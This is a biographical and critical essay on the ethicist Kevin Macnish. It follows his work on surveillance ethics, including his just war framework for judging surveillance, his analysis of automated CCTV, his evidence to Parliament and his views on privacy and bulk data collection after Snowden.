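# Kevin Macnish: from surveillance ethics to AI ethics consulting

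## From GCHQ to teaching applied ethics at Leeds, to 2018

Kevin Macnish is a British applied ethicist who writes on surveillance, privacy and artificial intelligence. He worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, before moving into philosophy. He then taught at the universities of Leeds and Twente, and joined the technology consultancy Sopra Steria in 2021.

A biography from 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, describes Macnish as a former analyst and manager at GCHQ and the US Department of Defense. The author note on the bookseller Schweitzer's page for the 2025 edition of his textbook calls him an "analyst" but doesn't mention a management role. ExpertFile's *Kevin Macnish*, a profile from his Leeds years, connects his background in surveillance work to his research on how and when such work could be justified.

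He returned to university in 2008 to take a doctorate in philosophy, according to his own account in Sopra Steria's *Introducing Dr Kevin Macnish, Head of Ethics and Sustainability Consulting*. Leeds awarded it in 2013. He worked there before he finished, since a biography on the site Technology and Society describes him as both a doctoral candidate and a "Teaching Fellow and Consultant". Later accounts differ about his rank at Leeds. Sopra Steria's *Kevin Macnish* calls him an assistant professor at both Leeds and Twente, while the University of Leeds' *Engineering Ethics biographies*, written after he moved to Twente in 2018, give that title only for his post at Twente. The Leeds version is probably more reliable, because the university employed him and wrote nearer the time.

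The post was at Leeds's Inter-Disciplinary Ethics Applied (IDEA) Centre, which teaches ethics to students of other subjects, runs a master's degree in applied and professional ethics, and sells ethical advice to outside organisations. Macnish lectured to undergraduates in engineering and computer science and led a master's module on privacy and confidentiality, according to his profile on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. His consultancy was largely ethical analysis for security and computing projects, several of them under the European Union's research programmes. He was also an independent ethics expert for the European Commission's research agency.

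Much of Macnish's audience worked in the security industry. The University of Leeds' *Security Consultancy* page lists talks at the Security and Counter-Terror Expo, at an infrastructure security conference in Bahrain in 2016, and on the ethics of drones at DSEi, a defence equipment fair. He also wrote for private investigators' trade journals. These people would carry out surveillance whether or not a philosopher approved, and his early work is mostly about the conditions under which they may do so.

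### Surveillance ethics as he found it

Philosophers had written little about the ethics of surveillance. Macnish's 2011 survey for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Surveillance Ethics*, opens with two images that had dominated the discussion: the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen supervisor could look into every cell, and Big Brother in George Orwell's *1984*. Macnish thinks both images mislead because they depict domination. He defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person or group for a particular reason, which includes parents watching a sleeping baby, and holds that it is ethically neutral in itself.

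Surveillance threatens privacy first. Some philosophers define privacy as control over information about oneself, others as a limit on other people's access. Surveillance also damages trust. People who know they are being watched tend to do what the watcher expects, so the watcher learns little about their character from their good behaviour, and they lose the chance to show that they would have behaved well anyway.

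To judge whether surveillance is justified, Macnish then asks why someone is watching, who has the authority to do it, whether it is necessary and what means are acceptable. Following the philosopher John Lango, he considers it necessary if no feasible alternative exists or if the alternatives are worse. Proportionality concerns how deeply surveillance intrudes. He finds fingerprinting schoolchildren so they can pay for lunch an extreme response to stolen lunch money. Discrimination means sparing people who are not legitimate targets, so it concerns how many people the surveillance catches. A tap on one telephone does well by this measure and a camera in a shopping centre does badly.

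Moral theories differ on this. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can accept cameras that film thousands of innocent shoppers if the cameras prevent enough crime. A deontologist, who starts from duties and rights, asks what those shoppers have done to make themselves liable to being filmed. Macnish observes that real justifications usually combine the two approaches, as when police film a whole square but follow only suspects.

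The remaining concerns are about effects on society. Social sorting divides people into categories that may carry old prejudices. Function creep is the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose. His example is the British identity card, which Parliament introduced in 1939 for security, national service and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using it. Chilling effects occur when citizens give up lawful protest or association because they fear what the state may do with its records.

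In his doctoral thesis, *Just surveillance?*, Macnish (2013) counted three categories of concern about surveillance in the work of the sociologist David Lyon, five in John Kleinig's and twenty-nine in Gary Marx's. He thought that each writer had missed things the others had seen, and that none had an ethical theory to explain why an item belonged on the list or how much it mattered. To remedy this, he borrowed a theory from the just war tradition, the body of thought on when and how states may fight.

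### Automating the camera operator

Macnish's *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), a paper on closed-circuit television (CCTV), starts from one idea in that tradition, that a war without a chance of success is unjust. Surveillance intrudes on people. If it fails to achieve its purpose, it has harmed them for nothing, so whether a system works is a moral question. He compares three arrangements. In manual surveillance, an operator picks out what to look at and decides what it means. In full automation, a computer does both. In partial automation, the computer picks and the operator decides.

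Manual systems overload the people who run them. In 2007 eight operators watched Glasgow's 420 monitors, about 50 each, and in 2011 Worcester had one employee for up to 100. Operators get bored, and they are prone to two well-studied lapses of vision. A person concentrating on one detail misses odd events elsewhere in the same scene, and a blink or a panning camera can hide even a large change. Operators therefore have to choose whom to watch.

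Camera operators choose their targets badly, according to evidence from the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong, who observed 25 operators at three British sites in 1995 and 1996. Teenagers made up less than 15% of the population but 39% of the people targeted, and 65% of those targeted for "no obvious reason". They accounted for only 18% of the resulting arrests. Macnish relies on these figures but also doubts them, because they were 15 years old when he wrote and came from council-run control rooms, while most British cameras were in commercial hands. He does not mention that the arrests arose from just 12 incidents, too few for a percentage to mean much.

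Macnish invents cities to show what is wrong with watching a group. Cleptopolis has 10,000 people, including 2,000 teenagers, all of whom shoplift. If there are 5,000 shoplifters in all, watching only teenagers wrongs no innocent person but misses 3,000 thieves. In Diebesstadt, 1,100 of the 2,000 teenagers steal and nobody else does, so the same policy puts 900 innocent teenagers under suspicion. Real towns have both problems at once. They also have a feedback loop, because operators who watch teenagers catch teenagers, and the arrest figures then seem to justify watching them. Macnish concludes with a presumption against group profiling. To overcome it, an authority must show that a significant majority of the group deserve the attention, that the benefits outweigh the wrongs, and that the surveillance is effective and warranted in the case at hand. He admits that he cannot say how many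 make a significant majority.

Profiling by behaviour often still singles out a group, even though it sounds fairer, because adults readily see teenagers standing around with their hoods up as threatening. It also produces many errors. Macnish's main example is SPOT, a programme in which US airport officers looked for signs of fear or deception in passengers' faces and body language. Between May 2004 and August 2008 they observed about 2 billion people, gave 151,943 a second screening, interviewed 14,104 and arrested 1,083, none of them for terrorism. Government auditors believed that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports without being stopped.

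Macnish does not think this proves that the programme failed. Nobody can count a system's false positives (innocent people it flags) or false negatives (guilty people it misses) until someone has defined its target. A terrorist flying to visit his mother may show no fear. If SPOT was meant to find him, it was hopeless, but if it was meant to find people about to attack a plane, missing him was no error. This is a fair point about the 16, but it is a weaker defence of interviewing the 13,021 people who then went free. Macnish himself doubts that many of those arrested, 39% of whom were in the country illegally, posed much threat to an airport.

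He also distinguishes false positives by how much harm they do. Someone an operator watches for a minute and then dismisses may never know it happened, whereas someone who is interviewed is delayed and humiliated. A good system can tolerate many early errors if they do little harm and a later stage removes them. Much of the case for partial automation depends on this.

Fully automated surveillance avoids operator fatigue, but a program that treats bending down beside a parked car as suspicious will also raise the alarm for a person tying a shoelace or stroking a dog, until someone writes in each exception. The philosopher Emrys Westacott had suggested that a speed camera, unlike a traffic policeman, is unaffected by a driver's race and manner. Macnish answers that programmers have prejudices too, and that biased code affects everyone the system monitors, not just the people on one operator's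 screens.

The bias need not be intentional. Macnish gives the example of software that infers from the way people walk whether they are together, so that a bag left with a friend does not set off an alert. Pedestrians average 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and studies had found that Germans and Indians tolerate different distances in a crowd. Software tuned to Western walkers might fail to detect that two travellers from elsewhere are together and report an abandoned bag. Macnish notes that the designers intended the software for use with a human operator. He also sees one advantage in code, which is that a programmer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once.

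Under partial automation, the computer monitors the footage and the operator judges what it finds, because a person is better at telling someone tying a shoelace from someone breaking in. An "unblinkered" operator can still look at every screen, with the computer's alerts to help, while a "blinkered" one sees only what the computer passes on. Blinkers protect privacy, as Macnish shows with the example of John, an operator who spots his former girlfriend Jessica going into a sex shop. She cannot see him, so she cannot choose to come back another day. If John were blinkered, he would not have seen her. Blinkers also give operators fewer chances to act on their prejudices, but fewer chances to show mercy too. Macnish recommended the unblinkered version for most cases at the time because the software of 2012 recognised so little, but he expected the blinkered version to become preferable as recognition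 improved.

The weak point is that an operator who trusts the machine may become complacent and approve whatever it suggests. Macnish's remedies are training, supervision and, more surprisingly, a system that makes errors. He suggests that operators will keep checking if they know that 60% of alerts will turn out to be false. The figure is an illustration, and he offers no trial to support it. People who see mostly false alarms might just as easily learn to ignore them.

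Automated facial recognition is a harder case for Macnish's argument than unattended bags. He mentions the technology only in passing, noting at the end of the paper that it was already in use and that little ethical analysis of this kind existed for it. He includes a human operator in the system to read intentions, which computers could not do. Checking a face match instead requires judging whether two pictures show the same person, and nothing in the paper establishes that a tired operator does that better than the software. Better software also makes things worse in one respect. On his reasoning it favours blinkering the operator, but a blinkered operator whose software is usually right has the fewest chances to notice what it missed and the most reason to agree with it. The case for partial automation here depends on how often operators actually reverse a wrong match, which has to be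 measured in the field.

### Evidence to the Commons committee

On 2 July 2014 Macnish gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into social media data. He appeared with Steve Wood of the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, and Mark Elliot, a privacy researcher from the University of Manchester. Asked for one ethical guideline to put in the report, Macnish said to do no harm as far as possible, and conceded that this might sound facetious (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2014).

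Macnish saw no reason to hold companies to a lower standard of informed consent than university researchers. He thought people should be told the risks and benefits, as university ethics boards already insist, but need not understand every process that their data will go through. Facebook had just been criticised for an experiment that altered what users saw to study their emotions, and had defended itself by citing its terms and conditions. Macnish pointed out that the word "research" appeared once in their 9,400 words. When David Heath, a member of the committee, asked whether companies would need informed consent every time they used information for research, Macnish replied, "I believe so, yes."

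That rule is hard to meet if people don't read the terms they agree to. At the session, Macnish estimated that one in 50 of his undergraduates had read Facebook's terms, and he wanted terms that a schoolchild could follow. Elliot doubted that people would read even 500 words and preferred technical help, such as an app that compares a site's terms with the user's preferences. He thought companies could use the same technology to ask for consent in real time.

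Macnish, a former GCHQ analyst, argued for restraint in counter-terrorism surveillance. He accepted that the state may seek a suspect's data with a warrant, but opposed collecting everyone's data to search through it. He criticised section 215 of the USA Patriot Act both for allowing such collection and for what he understood to be a secret official interpretation of it. Pamela Nash, another member, suggested that analysts might need to look at wider patterns to find people who were not yet suspects. He answered with the objection to profiling from his CCTV paper, asking whether a pattern that gave an 80% chance that someone was involved in terrorism would be enough to justify monitoring their calls. "I don't know," he said, but it made him uncomfortable because police may not stop and search a person on a statistical correlation alone.

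The committee reported on 28 November 2014. Its main finding, according to UK Parliament's *Social media firms told to simplify terms and conditions* (2014), was that social media terms and conditions were not fit to show that users had given informed consent. Its chair, Andrew Miller, cited the Facebook experiment as the reason for concern. The finding is close to what Macnish had told the committee, and his Leeds biographies say that the report quoted him several times. However, Parliament's summary names no witnesses, and other people had made the same complaint. The report's line about documents drafted for American courtrooms, quoted in Out-Law's *Online businesses must better explain their 'need' for personal data, say MPs*, echoes a remark Miller himself had made during the session.

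The MPs proposed milder remedies than their witness had. They asked the government to develop information standards that companies could sign up to, committing them to explain their use of data in clear and simple terms, and suggested an internationally recognised kitemark for responsible use. Miller hoped voluntary guidelines would be enough, but kept legislation as an option if they were not.

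## The doctoral argument: using just war principles to judge surveillance

Macnish wrote *Just surveillance?* under the supervision of Rob Lawlor, Chris Megone and Robin Le Poidevin. In it he mainly argues that the just war tradition raises every question we should ask about the ethics of surveillance. He made the case more briefly in a 2014 article in the journal *Surveillance & Society*, whose editors invited other scholars to reply.

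In the article Macnish goes through earlier writers' criteria and notes what each left out. Lyon's three criteria were participation, personhood and purpose, which Macnish reads as concerns about authority, harm and just cause. Kleinig came closest to the full set, but he did not ask whether surveillance falls on the right people, and he wrote with the police in mind and took their authority for granted. Marx's 29 principles reduce to seven concerns, which also omit the choice of target. When a reviewer told Marx that no formal argument supported his list, he replied that such an argument would be a Rosetta stone for philosophers in the field. British officials had already addressed the choice of target in their code for covert surveillance, where they told investigators to limit the monitoring of people who were not the intended target.

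Macnish concludes that the just war tradition contains everything on these lists and is complete. The comparison supports only the first claim, because the earlier writers may all have overlooked the same thing.

Macnish compares the ethics of war and surveillance, not the practices themselves, since war kills, maims and displaces people and surveillance rarely does so directly. Both ethics deal with harm that people should normally avoid but may sometimes have good reason to cause, and he suggests that just war principles may be good at limiting harm of any kind. The principles need adapting before they can be applied to cameras and telephone taps. He also limits the theory to adults who have not consented, because consent raises questions too large for a single article. He holds that surveillance without consent always does some harm, which something else must outweigh.

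### The nine principles

Seven principles govern the decision to carry out surveillance. Macnish calls them *jus ad speculandum*, after *jus ad bellum*, the Latin term for justice in going to war. Just cause means a good enough reason, such as protecting citizens' lives rather than a politician's pride. Correct intention means that the surveillant actually acts for that reason. A camera operator who is supposed to be looking for terrorists but watches people he finds attractive fails this test. Authority concerns who is watching. A legitimate state usually has a strong claim, and it may pass its authority to private investigators. The press's claim may grow as the state's weakens.

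Necessity means trying less harmful methods first, apart from any that would tip off the target. Declaration means announcing the surveillance, as when the authorities paint speed cameras yellow. The surveillance must also have a reasonable chance of achieving its purpose. Proportionality means that the foreseeable damage is in proportion to the reason for the surveillance.

The other two principles, *jus in speculando*, govern methods. The first is proportionality again, now applied to each method separately. Street cameras may be proportionate in a city where thieves often steal cars, but tapping every telephone there is not. The second, discrimination, comes from the rule that soldiers who take up arms lose their immunity from attack while civilians keep theirs. Macnish replaces soldiers and civilians with legitimate and illegitimate targets. Some just war writers add a ban on means that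 are evil in themselves and a duty to treat prisoners well. Macnish leaves both out of his nine principles, though he wonders whether mind reading might be a kind of surveillance that nobody should ever use.

His main worked example comes from the philosopher Anita Allen, who discussed how the computer company Hewlett-Packard monitored its employees' telephone conversations to find the source of a leak. Macnish thinks the company had just cause if the leak was purely commercial, but not if a whistle-blower was exposing malpractice. Allen believed that the company should have tried other methods first. Macnish is less sure, because questioning employees openly might have warned the leaker. Even with just cause, listening to the entire workforce may be disproportionate, since the company would overhear many innocent people talking to their doctors, banks and spouses.

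Macnish takes the example no further, but the remaining principles are easy to apply. The company would fail on intention if it used the leak as an excuse to listen for complaints about managers. It would fail on chance of success if the leaker never used an office telephone, and on discrimination if it had no evidence against most of the people it monitored.

### Watching people who may be innocent

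The principle of discrimination is harder to apply to surveillance targets than to soldiers in uniform. Investigators often watch people to find out whether they are guilty. If only the guilty are legitimate targets, whether the surveillance was justified seems to depend on luck.

Macnish argues that whether surveillance is justified depends on the evidence available beforehand. If the evidence was strong, there has been no miscarriage of justice even if the suspect turns out to be innocent, whereas surveillance without any evidence is wrong even if it exposes a criminal. He draws on a paper about luck and evidence in war by his supervisor, Lawlor.

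Thomsen (2019), a researcher at the Danish Institute of Human Rights, disagrees in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*. He imagines a woman called Sneaky, whose odd behaviour would persuade any reasonable observer that she was up to serious mischief, but who is just slightly neurotic and unlucky with coincidences. He holds that watching her is wrong, although nobody deserves blame for it. This fits better with Macnish's own statement that a person wrongly suspected of a crime has not waived any rights. It also helps explain why the state might owe Sneaky an apology. Macnish's test is more useful to an investigator, though, who has to decide before knowing the truth.

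### Are the nine necessary and sufficient?

Macnish claims that the nine principles together are necessary and sufficient to justify surveillance, which would mean that surveillance is justified if it meets all nine and unjustified if it fails any. Yet he writes in the same article that authority is desirable but may not be necessary. He counts declaration among the necessary principles, then concedes that announcing a covert operation could defeat its purpose. He suggests that the public can know that an intelligence agency exists without knowing what it is doing.

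He soon loosened both requirements. In *Justifying Surveillance*, an essay for the website E-International Relations, Macnish (2015) lists eight principles, with proportionality appearing only once. He calls strict rules on authority and declaration too restrictive, partly because they would stop citizens from monitoring the powerful. For covert surveillance, he proposes declaring it to someone other than the target, as police do when they obtain a warrant. This is sensible for the police, but a citizen gathering evidence against a corrupt minister may have nobody safe to tell.

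So at most seven of the nine principles are strictly necessary. Meeting all nine could still be enough to justify surveillance, but only if no method of surveillance is wrong in itself. If mind reading is always wrong, an investigator who used it could satisfy all nine principles and still act wrongly. The list works better as a set of questions than as a definition of justified surveillance.

### The debate of 2014

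Four people responded in the journal: the privacy campaigner Gus Hosein, the ethicist Elin Palm, the theologian Eric Stoddart, and Gary Marx, whose 29 principles Macnish had tried to replace. Macnish (2014) answered them together in *Response*.

Stoddart was the most hostile. He thought surveillance was too broad to have its own ethics, though there might be an ethics of surveillance in schools or in elderly care. Macnish replied that medicine and business are just as broad, and that having a good reason for surveillance matters as much in a care home as in a supermarket. Stoddart also called the neglect of consent "a disastrous omission". Macnish pointed out that he had deliberately excluded people who consent, whose cases raise separate problems of coercion and exploitation.

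Stoddart worried that the just war tradition, itself contested, might hide the values it relies on, while Palm thought Macnish's model lacked foundational values. Macnish answered that they could not both be right. He argued that the tradition was committed to limiting harm, in a broadly deontological way, and that centuries of argument over it were a strength. This only partly answers Palm, because a commitment to limiting harm doesn't establish which effects count as harms or how much each matters. Macnish had himself criticised Lyon, Kleinig and Marx in his thesis for lacking an underlying ethical theory.

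Hosein feared that a ready-made theory would bypass public consultation. Macnish replied that consultation and moral argument serve different purposes, since a vote to legalise apartheid would not make apartheid right. He agreed with Hosein, Palm and Stoddart that readers might go looking for resemblances between surveillance and war, but he thought the critics had done so themselves when they assumed that only a state could have authority. For Macnish, a suitable authority is someone appointed by an appropriate body to a trusted and accountable role, with limits set by the context. He agreed with Palm that this account needed more work.

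The sharpest exchange was over proportionality, which Stoddart called "intrinsically deceptive" because it suggests that people can measure things they cannot. Macnish agreed that they often can't, but noted that courts face the same problem when they fit a punishment to a crime, and nobody proposes to allow disproportionate sentences. Stoddart also argued that a camera in a street where political activists live might do more harm than tapping a whole city's telephones. Macnish replied that those activists live in the city, so the taps would catch them too.

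Marx (2014), in *Toward an Imperial System of Surveillance Ethics*, was far warmer, opening with "Bravo!" He found nine principles more workable than 29, but thought they suited conflict best and barely addressed contracts or care. He also noted that avoiding harm is different from doing good. Macnish agreed that surveillance can do good and added that it might sometimes be a duty, as some just war theorists think fighting can be.

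Two of Marx's objections went largely unanswered. He thought that in an outbreak of a catastrophic disease, when nobody knows who is infected, it was better to monitor everyone than to discriminate. He also described surveillance as a series of stages, from choosing a subject through collecting and analysing data to deciding what finally happens to the data, and thought different wrongs were likely at each stage. Macnish's 2014 article mentions how surveillants store and use information, but under the principle of authority, the only one he considered dispensable.

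Macnish made his clearest concessions to Palm. She had complained that he concentrated on privacy and neglected harms to autonomy and liberty. He called this fair, though he thought it added to the harms to be weighed without changing the principles. She also proposed another stage, modelled on *jus post bellum* (justice after war), to stop surveillance from continuing out of habit. Macnish said his principles already required people to stop surveillance once they had achieved their purpose, but he welcomed a review of finished operations, which could compensate victims and help prevent future injustices.

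### Weighing harm against benefit

Macnish (2015) discusses proportionality, the principle Stoddart most disliked, more fully in *An Eye for an Eye*, published in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*. The paper starts with a 2008 case in which Poole Borough Council suspected a family of lying about its address to get its children into a popular school. For two weeks, council staff followed the family when it went out and noted which lights were on in the house. The civil rights group Liberty called this disproportionate, and Macnish set out to explain what that means.

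He first separates proportionality from necessity. Suppose a superstitious man is trying to kill someone and will stop if his victim says "abracadabra" three times. Killing him would be proportionate to the threat, but unnecessary.

To decide which benefits count, Macnish borrows from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. The Second World War revived the American economy, but Hurka excludes this from the case for fighting it because nobody may kill for economic gain. A benefit counts only if it could justify the war by itself or if it belongs to what Hurka calls a contributing cause. Deterring future aggressors is a contributing cause because it can't justify a war alone but adds weight once something else does. Macnish calls all other benefits peripheral. In Poole, catching parents who cheat and deterring others would count, but providing work for the council's staff would not. A voyeur's pleasure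 wouldn't count either. Macnish is also wary of counting other crimes that surveillance might happen to uncover. Otherwise police could justify following a minor burglar by supposing, without evidence, that he might also be a terrorist.

Macnish counts all reasonably foreseeable harms, however distant, but gives some less weight than others. A wiretap harms a woman who is building a bomb, but her own actions reduce the weight of that harm. He lists twelve kinds of harm, including chilling effects, loss of trust and pressure to conform, and uses intrusiveness as a rough guide to them all. Time cards at work intrude a little, cameras more, and cameras in the staff toilets much more. Recording a conversation usually intrudes more than recording who called whom and for how long, although he notes that call records can reveal an affair or an illness.

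Many cases will be too close to call. Macnish would treat these as disproportionate, because the harms are real and caution would prevent them, but he accepts that this is controversial.

In discussing methods, Macnish applies proportionality to people who are liable to surveillance because of what they have done. Bugging a suspected shoplifter's house around the clock is disproportionate even if he is guilty. Harm to bystanders comes under discrimination and the doctrine of double effect, which can permit unintended harm to innocent people for a serious enough reason. Applying proportionality to liable people makes the analogy with war harder to sustain, because on the standard view, as Hurka describes it, soldiers may kill almost any number of enemy soldiers to save one of their own. Macnish rejects that view. He imagines invaders with machine guns and tactical nuclear weapons attacking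 an island whose defenders have spears and blowpipes, and judges the battle disproportionate. He may be right, but he had turned to the just war tradition for ready-made answers, and here he has to revise it to keep the comparison.

### Is a necessity test enough?

Thomsen considers this the most detailed treatment of its kind but rejects much of it. He objects that Macnish has no rule for deciding which benefits are peripheral. In one of his examples, a country could justly fight either of two wars for humanitarian reasons, but one would also open trade routes that lift its people out of poverty. That seems a reason to choose that war, so the economic benefit must count for something. His surveillance example is Grey, a lonely woman estranged from her children, whose one joy is secretly watching them and her grandchildren in a park once a month. Perhaps she shouldn't do it, but Thomsen doubts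 that her joy counts for nothing.

Macnish counts all harms but only some benefits, which invites a more technical objection. If surveillance would save someone's life as a peripheral benefit, the person's survival doesn't count in favour of watching, but their death would count against not watching. These are the same fact described in two ways, and the choice of description shouldn't affect what anyone ought to do. Macnish could reply that saving a life is never peripheral, but the problem will recur with any benefit whose loss would be a harm.

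Thomsen is less convincing against the presumption of disproportionality. He thinks Macnish would have to forbid a harmless health monitor of uncertain value even when the wearer agrees to it. But the theory does not cover people who consent, and Macnish writes that proportionality is not in question where there is no harm.

Thomsen proposes replacing proportionality with a broad test of necessity. Surveillance passes if it achieves a better balance of good over bad than any alternative, including doing nothing. If it does more harm than good, doing nothing is better, so a separate proportionality test would be redundant. The philosopher Seumas Miller treats necessity and proportionality as separate tests. In *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* (2021), he gives the example of a police officer who can stop a fleeing pickpocket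 only by shooting him. A shot in the leg may be the least harmful way to stop him, yet it is still disproportionate.

Thomsen would also condemn the shot, because his test compares it with letting the thief go. The disagreement is therefore about whether giving up the aim counts as an alternative. Asking about proportionality separately, as Macnish does, is useful in practice because an official who looks only for the least intrusive way to catch a family in Poole has already assumed that catching them is worth some intrusion. Thomsen would still keep proportionality as a quick first filter.

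### Surveillance without a war's beginning or end

Miller's main target is just intelligence theory, a parallel effort to apply just war principles to spying. Macnish had joined that effort himself. In *Persons, Personhood and Proportionality* (Macnish 2016), he defends the approach of Michael Quinlan, David Omand and Ross Bellaby, but accepts that there is weight in the criticism that the principles give little real guidance. He tries to provide guidance on coercive methods of gathering intelligence. He argues that these methods attack personhood and the wider community as well as the individual, so they are justifiable only in rare cases.

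Miller thinks the problem is more basic. War should be a last resort, whereas intelligence is usually a first resort, because a government needs it to decide whether to fight. Macnish had partly allowed for this in 2014, when he noted that covert surveillance may be useless if every other method must be tried first. But his answer about prior evidence is harder to extend to intelligence, because a detective starts with a suspect, while an analyst may start by asking whether any threat exists and so can't say in advance what the answer will be worth.

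Miller also finds that the division between decision and methods fits intelligence work badly, because that work continues while threats come and go. He prefers to distinguish setting up something like a bulk database from running a particular operation with it. The principle of discrimination is also looser in intelligence work than in war, since an intelligence officer may sometimes deceive a terrorist's innocent relative to get information, but a soldier may never deliberately kill one. Miller argues too that espionage is subject to a principle of reciprocity that just war theory lacks. If he is right, Macnish is wrong to claim that the tradition misses nothing, at least for states that spy on one another. Macnish's framework is easier to defend for an operation with a named target and a clear end, such as the one in Poole.

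### The textbook and the return to the analogy

Macnish's *The Ethics of Surveillance* (2018) applies his thinking to many more settings. After about 75 pages on the history of the subject, consent and the harms of surveillance, it has chapters on 11 contexts, including espionage, policing, welfare, journalism, the workplace and care for the young and the old. In *You Are Being Watched*, a review for *Metascience*, O’Hara (2018) praised the book's even-handedness and its attention to subjects that philosophers had ignored. The chapter on private investigators had only two references to draw on.

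O'Hara, who worked in computer science at Southampton, found the book repetitive because the same harms and the same questions about proportion recur across contexts. The repetition is a fault in a textbook, but it supports Macnish against Stoddart, who had denied that there could be an ethics of surveillance in general. O'Hara's more serious complaint was that the book had a "technology-shaped hole". For example, infrared cameras can detect heat patterns inside a house from the street, and it is unclear whether using one counts as a search or only as looking at a wall. The book had little on such questions, two pages on social networks and very little on machine learning, although Macnish had written about automated cameras six years earlier.

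Macnish returned to his original argument in a ten-page article, "Surveillance Ethics and the Just-War Analogy". PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, lists it in the *Washington University Review of Philosophy* for 2023. That year he and Adam Henschke also published an edited collection, *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency*, prompted by the Covid-19 pandemic.

One of its chapters, *Surveillance without baddies* (2023), takes up the kind of case Marx had raised nine years earlier. It asks whether people who caught the virus through no fault of their own, and mean no harm, can be liable to surveillance because they might infect others. If so, a person can be liable without having done anything wrong, unlike Macnish's shoplifters and terrorists. Otherwise, the principle of discrimination would forbid a health authority to trace an outbreak, because tracing would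 mean monitoring illegitimate targets.

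## Privacy, big data and AI ethics research at Twente, 2018 to 2021

Macnish was an assistant professor at the University of Twente in the Netherlands from 2018 to 2021. The University of Leeds gives his subject as ethics and technology, while *Kevin Macnish, CIPP/E*, a profile from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives it as ethics and IT and places him in the philosophy department. The profile lists his research fields as privacy, AI, surveillance and security. By then he had worked on ten EU research projects and written a chapter on the ethics of cybersecurity for an Oxford handbook. He also remained a visiting research fellow at Leeds.

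One of Macnish's co-authors from Twente was Haleh Asgarinia, whose publications are listed on the University of Twente's *H. Asgarinia MSc (Haleh)* page. Their 2023 chapter on privacy and the media discusses whether groups, as well as individuals, can have privacy. Most of Macnish's work on privacy in this period concerned an older dispute about what "privacy" means.

### The diary in the coffee shop

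In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), were collecting internet and telephone data in bulk. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the US senator Rand Paul called this a breach of privacy. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said its programmes protected privacy. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) argues that the two sides defined privacy differently. He wrote the paper at Leeds, whose repository has held it since March 2016.

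On the control account, people lose privacy when they lose control over information about themselves, whether or not anyone looks at it, so the agencies invaded the privacy of whole populations. On the access account, people lose privacy only when someone accesses the information, so the agencies invaded the privacy of the much smaller number whose records an analyst opened. Macnish, who used to work for one of the agencies, agrees with them that the access account is right. He still thinks bulk collection does harm, possibly more than reading the data would.

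His main example is a diary left in a coffee shop. The owner comes back half an hour later and finds it on a stranger's table. He panics, but she explains that she picked it up to keep it safe and hasn't opened it. The owner had no control over the diary for half an hour, but Macnish thinks the owner lost no privacy.

He then varies the story by making the owner a public figure with something to hide. If the stranger reads the diary out of curiosity, lies about it and does nothing more, the owner loses privacy but suffers no other harm. She might instead read it and demand £100,000 to keep quiet. In a third version, she hasn't read a word, but she guesses from his face that the diary contains a scandal and demands the money anyway. The owner is blackmailed even though his privacy is intact. Macnish judges this bluff worse than the secret reading because the owner loses his security. The comparison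 explains his claim that taking control of information can do more harm than violating privacy.

Macnish concludes that control is neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy. His diary example supports only the first claim, because it shows that someone can lose control and keep his privacy. To show that control is insufficient, he needs a case where someone keeps control and still loses privacy, which he gives elsewhere in the paper. Someone who shows a friend a personal letter fully controls the decision but, Macnish holds, gives up some privacy in exchange for intimacy.

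The letter comes from Julie Inness, the philosopher who had defended the control account most thoroughly. She thought it absurd that a person who confides in a friend has lost privacy, since the two of them now share it. She also objected that, on the access account, Robinson Crusoe had too much privacy and should have been grateful to his rescuer for taking it away. Macnish replies that not every fact about a person is private, so a rescuer who notices that Crusoe has grown a beard has learned nothing private about him.

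Inness's hardest case is a woman who hides under her bed from a peeping Tom. He sees nothing of her, but she would surely say that he was invading her privacy. Macnish agrees that the man has invaded a private space by looking into her bedroom. But he says the man has only threatened her privacy with respect to information, and that everyday speech is too loose to settle the matter. This reply is risky because Macnish's own case for the access account depends on readers sharing his reaction to the unopened diary.

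### What is wrong with collecting data nobody reads

One objection is that a diary left on a table is an accident, whereas the agencies went looking for data. Macnish responds with the example of a spy who points a laser microphone at the window of a house where a couple are talking. If the spy hears them, he violates their privacy. If the couple suspect him and play music at the window, he hears nothing and they keep their privacy, although he has wronged them by trying.

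Another objection is that an email account is a private space, like a bedroom, which an intruder can violate without learning anything new. Macnish answers that the agencies mostly intercepted messages in transit, without breaking into accounts. He compares this to a letter travelling in a borrowed briefcase. With permission from the briefcase's owner and the courier, the state scans the case and asks the courier where he is coming from and going to, and when, but doesn't read the letter. Macnish admits that some invasion of private space may remain. He also concedes more than he acknowledges with this example, since someone has still obtained information, namely the addresses and times.

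He gives two reasons to object to bulk collection without calling it a loss of privacy. The first is that privacy protects other things, security above all, and these can be harmed even when no privacy is lost. Citizens who can't tell whether the state is reading their messages are like the prisoners in Bentham's Panopticon, and may give up protest and open debate even if no official ever reads the messages.

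The second ground is risk. Macnish takes it from the philosophers Hélène Hermansson and Sven Ove Hansson, who ask of any risky decision who makes it, who benefits and who would be harmed, and from Jonathan Wolff, who worked through the possible combinations. A celebrity couple deciding whether to sell their wedding photographs make the choice, get the money and lose the privacy. Once a stranger has the celebrity's diary, the stranger makes the choice and would profit, while the celebrity would suffer the harm. Wolff's example of this arrangement is the bankers who took risks with other people's money before the crash of 2007–08. People in the stranger's position tend to take too many risks, so the diary's owner has reason to fear the worst. Macnish says the owner both feels and is vulnerable.

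A state may hold back because of its laws or principles, as the stranger in the coffee shop did. But citizens can't easily check whether a secret agency is holding back, and Macnish thinks it is rational for them to worry.

The two grounds apply to different cases. People do not feel insecure about a programme they have never heard of, so before Snowden's disclosures the first ground applied only to those who already suspected something. The risk existed even while the programme was secret, so it is the better argument against secret collection, but it is also the one an agency can weaken by improving its safeguards.

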